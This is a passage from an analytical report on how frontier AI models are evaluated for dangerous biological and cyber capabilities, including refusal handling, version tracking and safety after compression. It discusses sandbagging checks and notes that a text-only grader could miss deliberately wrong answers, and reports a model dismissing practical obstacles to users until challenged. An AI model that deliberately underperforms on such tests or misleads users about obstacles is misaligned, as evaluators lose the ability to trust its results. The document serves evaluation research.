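Still, VCT can overstate the ability of an undamaged model. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average, yet the experts who worked with it found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. It also told users that practical obstacles weren't a problem until someone challenged it. Some users knew enough to catch the errors, but others carried them into their plans. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 largely because of weaknesses like these, which a set of separate questions would be unlikely to reveal.

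VCT also does little to separate recent models. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a VCT score of 0.574 for that model, almost the same as Mythos 5.1's score five months later. A trial with human participants was more informative. Users of Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for users of the older Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but a single critical failure may ruin a plan, so a score that gives credit for each correct part could be fairly high for a plan that would not work.

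Tests with people have their own problems, including small samples. Two of the chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. It can also be unclear what result would count as dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for the next version of the model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although most participants said they couldn't have finished the task in time without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not reach CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. This is a fair criticism, much like Singh's complaint that developers claim a compressed model is equivalent to the original without first setting a margin.

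Replacing multiple choice with written designs doesn't guarantee a better test either. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA design test because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept ones that wouldn't. A low score would therefore be weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, and a high score could come from designs that wouldn't work.

OpenAI uses a similar mixture of formats. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures that was originally multiple choice. It also lists a troubleshooting test, a virology test on which more than one option can be right, and several tasks on predicting biological measurements. Since ProtocolQA exists in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats, it would suit a paired experiment on a compressed model.

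OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests it uses to assess High and Critical biological capability from "additional informational assessments". This lets readers see which results bear on the decision. A weakness in a multiple-choice test matters much less if the test only provides background.

SecureBio's World Class Bio shows how an evaluator can grade open answers more strictly. It has 96 questions on rare expert knowledge, and the grader checks each answer for points it must contain and points it must not. The second check helps when a damaged model writes several incompatible answers. An early version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on this test and 52.0% on VCT, but the two tests' questions differ too much to conclude from the similar scores that the format made no difference.

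Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1's cybersecurity capabilities with ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Their names suggest that the model has to find or exploit flaws in software rather than choose answers. Such tests are much closer to the real activity, but they can become too easy. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. With a score that high, a compressed copy could lose some ability with little or no change in its score.

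Outside institutes also test for other kinds of risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute under alignment and monitorability, meaning what a model tends to do and how well people can oversee it. Good results on these evaluations would not show that a compressed copy lacks a dangerous skill.

### Which version took the test

Small differences between versions of a model can change a safety result, so readers need to know exactly which version the evaluator tested. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is only partly clear about this. Its summary states that all the risk evaluations used the final snapshot, the model as it stood at the end of training. But according to the more detailed account, several scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic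 used it for red teaming and the CB-1 tests because refusals had lowered the scores.

That account identifies the snapshots but not the numerical precision at which the model ran, which would take one line to state. The omission may not matter if the company tests and serves the model in the same way. But if it tests at 16 bits and serves at a lower precision, or the reverse, the results describe a slightly different model.

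Changes in the test software can affect scores too. Anthropic updated its version of VCT so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. With the update, Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and with only 322 questions they may well be noise. But careful 4-bit quantization might also change a score by about 3 or 4 points, so a software update between two tests could hide such a loss or be mistaken for one.

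Outside evaluators have less control. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026, with the biological content filters off. It reports which version it used for the question tests and how much reasoning the model could do. But it couldn't properly compare how often GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 refused harmful prompts, because the filters had been on for GPT-5.4.

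An outside evaluator may not be testing the intended model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how several organizations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5 after its release. The system refused some prompts and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the reported fallback rate was 100%. If every task triggers the fallback, a low score is little evidence of what Fable 5 can do.

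The right version of a model to test depends on the question. To learn what an ordinary user can get from it, the evaluator should test the complete service with its filters. To learn what someone could do with stolen or published weights, the evaluator should remove the filters and try to overcome refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of the second kind. The company tested the model as an agent without its additional production safeguards and used a helpful-only variant to measure how well it could run a simulated influence campaign.

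### Refusals that look like ignorance

Refusals can make a capability look absent even in an undamaged model. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on viruses of particular concern. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. On the questions they answered, both did better than the pre-release GPT-5.5, which answered almost everything and scored 64.7%. If an evaluator counted every refusal as a wrong answer, Opus 4 would score below 10%, regardless of its ability.

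SecureBio therefore also calculates scores on only the answered questions. This correction can mislead in the other direction, because a model may refuse the hardest questions or the ones closest to real misuse. A safer approach is to report a range. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score without refusals would lie between

(1 − r) · a and (1 − r) · a + r

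If a model refuses 35% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, its accuracy on the full test could be anywhere from 45.5% to 80.5%. The lower figure assumes that it would have got every refused question wrong, and the higher one assumes that it would have got them all right. With 90% refusals and the same accuracy on the rest, the range is 7% to 97%, so the test result gives almost no information about the model's ability.

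Refusals are hard to count because a model can refuse and help in the same answer. In SecureBio's tests of protein design, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined, offered a safer alternative, and then gave information that satisfied the original request. On one task, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still earned points. A grader that looked only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have recorded these answers as complete refusals.

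Testing a helpful-only version avoids most refusals, but that version has also been altered. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic also suggests that some weaknesses red teamers found, such as poor scientific calibration, may be more pronounced in that version. If so, removing refusals could make the model look less capable than the version users receive. Running the harmless parts of the same tests on both versions would show the size of this effect.

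A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, covering partly trained, final and helpful-only versions of the model. Another Claude model then graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. This should catch obvious cases, but a grader that reads only the text could miss a deliberately wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake.

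One advantage of multiple-choice tests is that they can expose deliberate failure. A model that scores only 5% on a long four-option test, where guessing would score about 25%, must be using some knowledge to avoid the right answers, provided that it answered every question and the answer key is correct. On a written test, guessing scores close to zero, so a score of zero can result from either deliberate failure or ignorance.

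### Safety scores after compression

von Rad and colleagues also tested whether compressed models stay safe. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), refusal of requests for misuse, and the ability to avoid refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. All figures in the table are retention percentages.

| Model and method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
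|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, AWQ (4-bit) | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| LLaMA, GPTQ (4-bit) | 99.9 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| LLaMA, Wanda 2:4 | 61.1 | 30.7 | 95.7 |
| Qwen, AWQ (4-bit) | 99.0 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
| Qwen, GPTQ (4-bit) | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen, Wanda | 90.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen, Wanda 2:4 | 82.8 | 50.5 | 89.3 |

The comparison between AWQ and GPTQ is the most relevant for a developer about to release a 4-bit model. On LLaMA, their knowledge scores were nearly identical, but GPTQ lost about 16% of its safety score, while AWQ lost only 2%. On Qwen, GPTQ had the better reasoning score but the worse safety score, so a written math test would have been no better than multiple choice as a guide to safety.

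Von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and retained safety across 17 combinations of model and method, so performance barely predicted safety. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not statistically significant either. Truthfulness, robustness to input changes, and ethics followed performance much more closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90.

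Seventeen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The 95% confidence interval for safety runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 even if we treat the combinations as independent, although they all come from just two original models. The data for fairness and privacy are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong positive one. The result is a good reason not to assume that safety follows performance, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

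The pruned LLaMA in the table suggests one reason why the correlation is so weak. It lost nearly all its ability on MMLU and GSM8K, yet it kept 95.7% of its safety score. Perhaps it stopped giving harmful answers because it could no longer give useful ones. Qwen's results fit this explanation, since the more heavily damaged 2:4 version had a higher safety score than the ordinary Wanda version. LLaMA's results don't fit it, because the ordinary Wanda version was the more capable of the two and scored 100.7 for safety. Separate counts of refusals, harmful answers and unreadable text would show whether the explanation is right.

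The combined score also makes it hard to tell how dangerous a drop is. The score could fall by the same amount because GPTQ made a model refuse more harmless questions, which wouldn't help an attacker, or because it made the model easier to jailbreak, which would be a serious problem. A developer would need the three component scores before deciding whether to release the quantized copy.

The grading adds some uncertainty because two automatic graders judged 12 of the 30 reliability tests. In a check on 200 answers, one grader, GPT-4o, agreed with people 97% of the time. The other, a smaller model trained to recognize harmful responses, agreed 91% of the time, or 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is adequate for detecting large differences but less reliable for gaps of a few points.

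Approval of every compressed version therefore needs to include refusal tests. SecureBio's BioTIER is a useful model for these because it divides its 542 prompts into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. The second set is needed because a model that refuses everything would pass the first. A broken model could still pass both if the grader counted any non-refusal as an answer to a harmless prompt, so the grader should also check that the answers make sense.

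### When a failed multiple-choice test is good evidence

There is a reasonable argument for using multiple choice to rule out a dangerous capability. Picking a right answer from a list is usually easier than producing it, and producing one answer is easier than completing a long project. A model that can't even recognize the facts a project requires probably can't carry it out. On this view, multiple choice is a cautious test because it tends to overstate a model's ability, so a model that still fails is unlikely to be dangerous.

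The argument works well for an ordinary model that tries to answer every question, does well on similar harmless questions, and has no outside information to draw on. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered text are a good example.

A model that fails a multiple-choice quiz from memory could still be dangerous if it can look up the facts and use them. Testers generally let Mythos 5.1 use web search and research tools. For a model with such tools, the ability to plan and correct mistakes may matter more than stored knowledge.

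Recognizing the right answer isn't always easier than producing it. In Chandak and colleagues' comparison on hard mathematics, the model was right in writing and wrong in multiple choice in 15% of the cases where the two formats disagreed. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability can't ignore these cases, even though they are a minority.

Failing a multiple-choice test is evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge only if a model with that knowledge would probably have passed. This inference is weakest when someone has altered the model in a way that changes how it chooses options. If its logits have collapsed, as they can after negative preference optimization (NPO), the model fails whether or not the knowledge is still in its weights.

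A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability. A working model with the ability would fail the test 2% of the time, and a model without it would fail 95% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.95) ≈ 2%

Now suppose that, if the model does have the ability, there is a 40% chance that unlearning has only disrupted its choices, in which case it would also fail 95% of the time. The overall chance that a model with the ability fails becomes 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.39. After the same failure, the probability that it has the ability is

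0.39 / (0.39 + 0.95) ≈ 29%

The numbers are invented, but they show why the same score can be strong evidence for one model and weak evidence for another.

An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty with harmless control questions that are close to the removed subject and in the same format as the hazardous ones. If the model answers the controls as well as the original model did but fails the hazardous questions, a general collapse is unlikely. Some of the controls should follow a sentence about the removed subject, because such sentences exposed the damage in Ling and colleagues' RMU models. The evaluator should also ask for written answers to the controls and check that they are readable.

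Passing the controls doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The model may have learned to avoid only the hazardous answers, and an outsider with the weights could train that habit away. Before publishing the weights, the developer should therefore retrain some copies on a little of the removed material and others on something unrelated, then repeat both the multiple-choice and the written tests. If the score rises after training on the removed material, the model may have learned the material anew rather than recovered it. To tell these apart, the developer could give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, and compare how quickly the two improve.

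A model that scores exactly 25% may still know some of the answers. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the margin of error is about 2.4 points. A model that knew 3% of the answers, or about 40 questions, and guessed the rest would score about 27%, which is within that margin. Whether those 40 answers matter depends on what they are. To identify them, the evaluator should reorder the options and check which questions the model still gets right. It should still answer the questions it knows but miss most of the ones it had guessed correctly.
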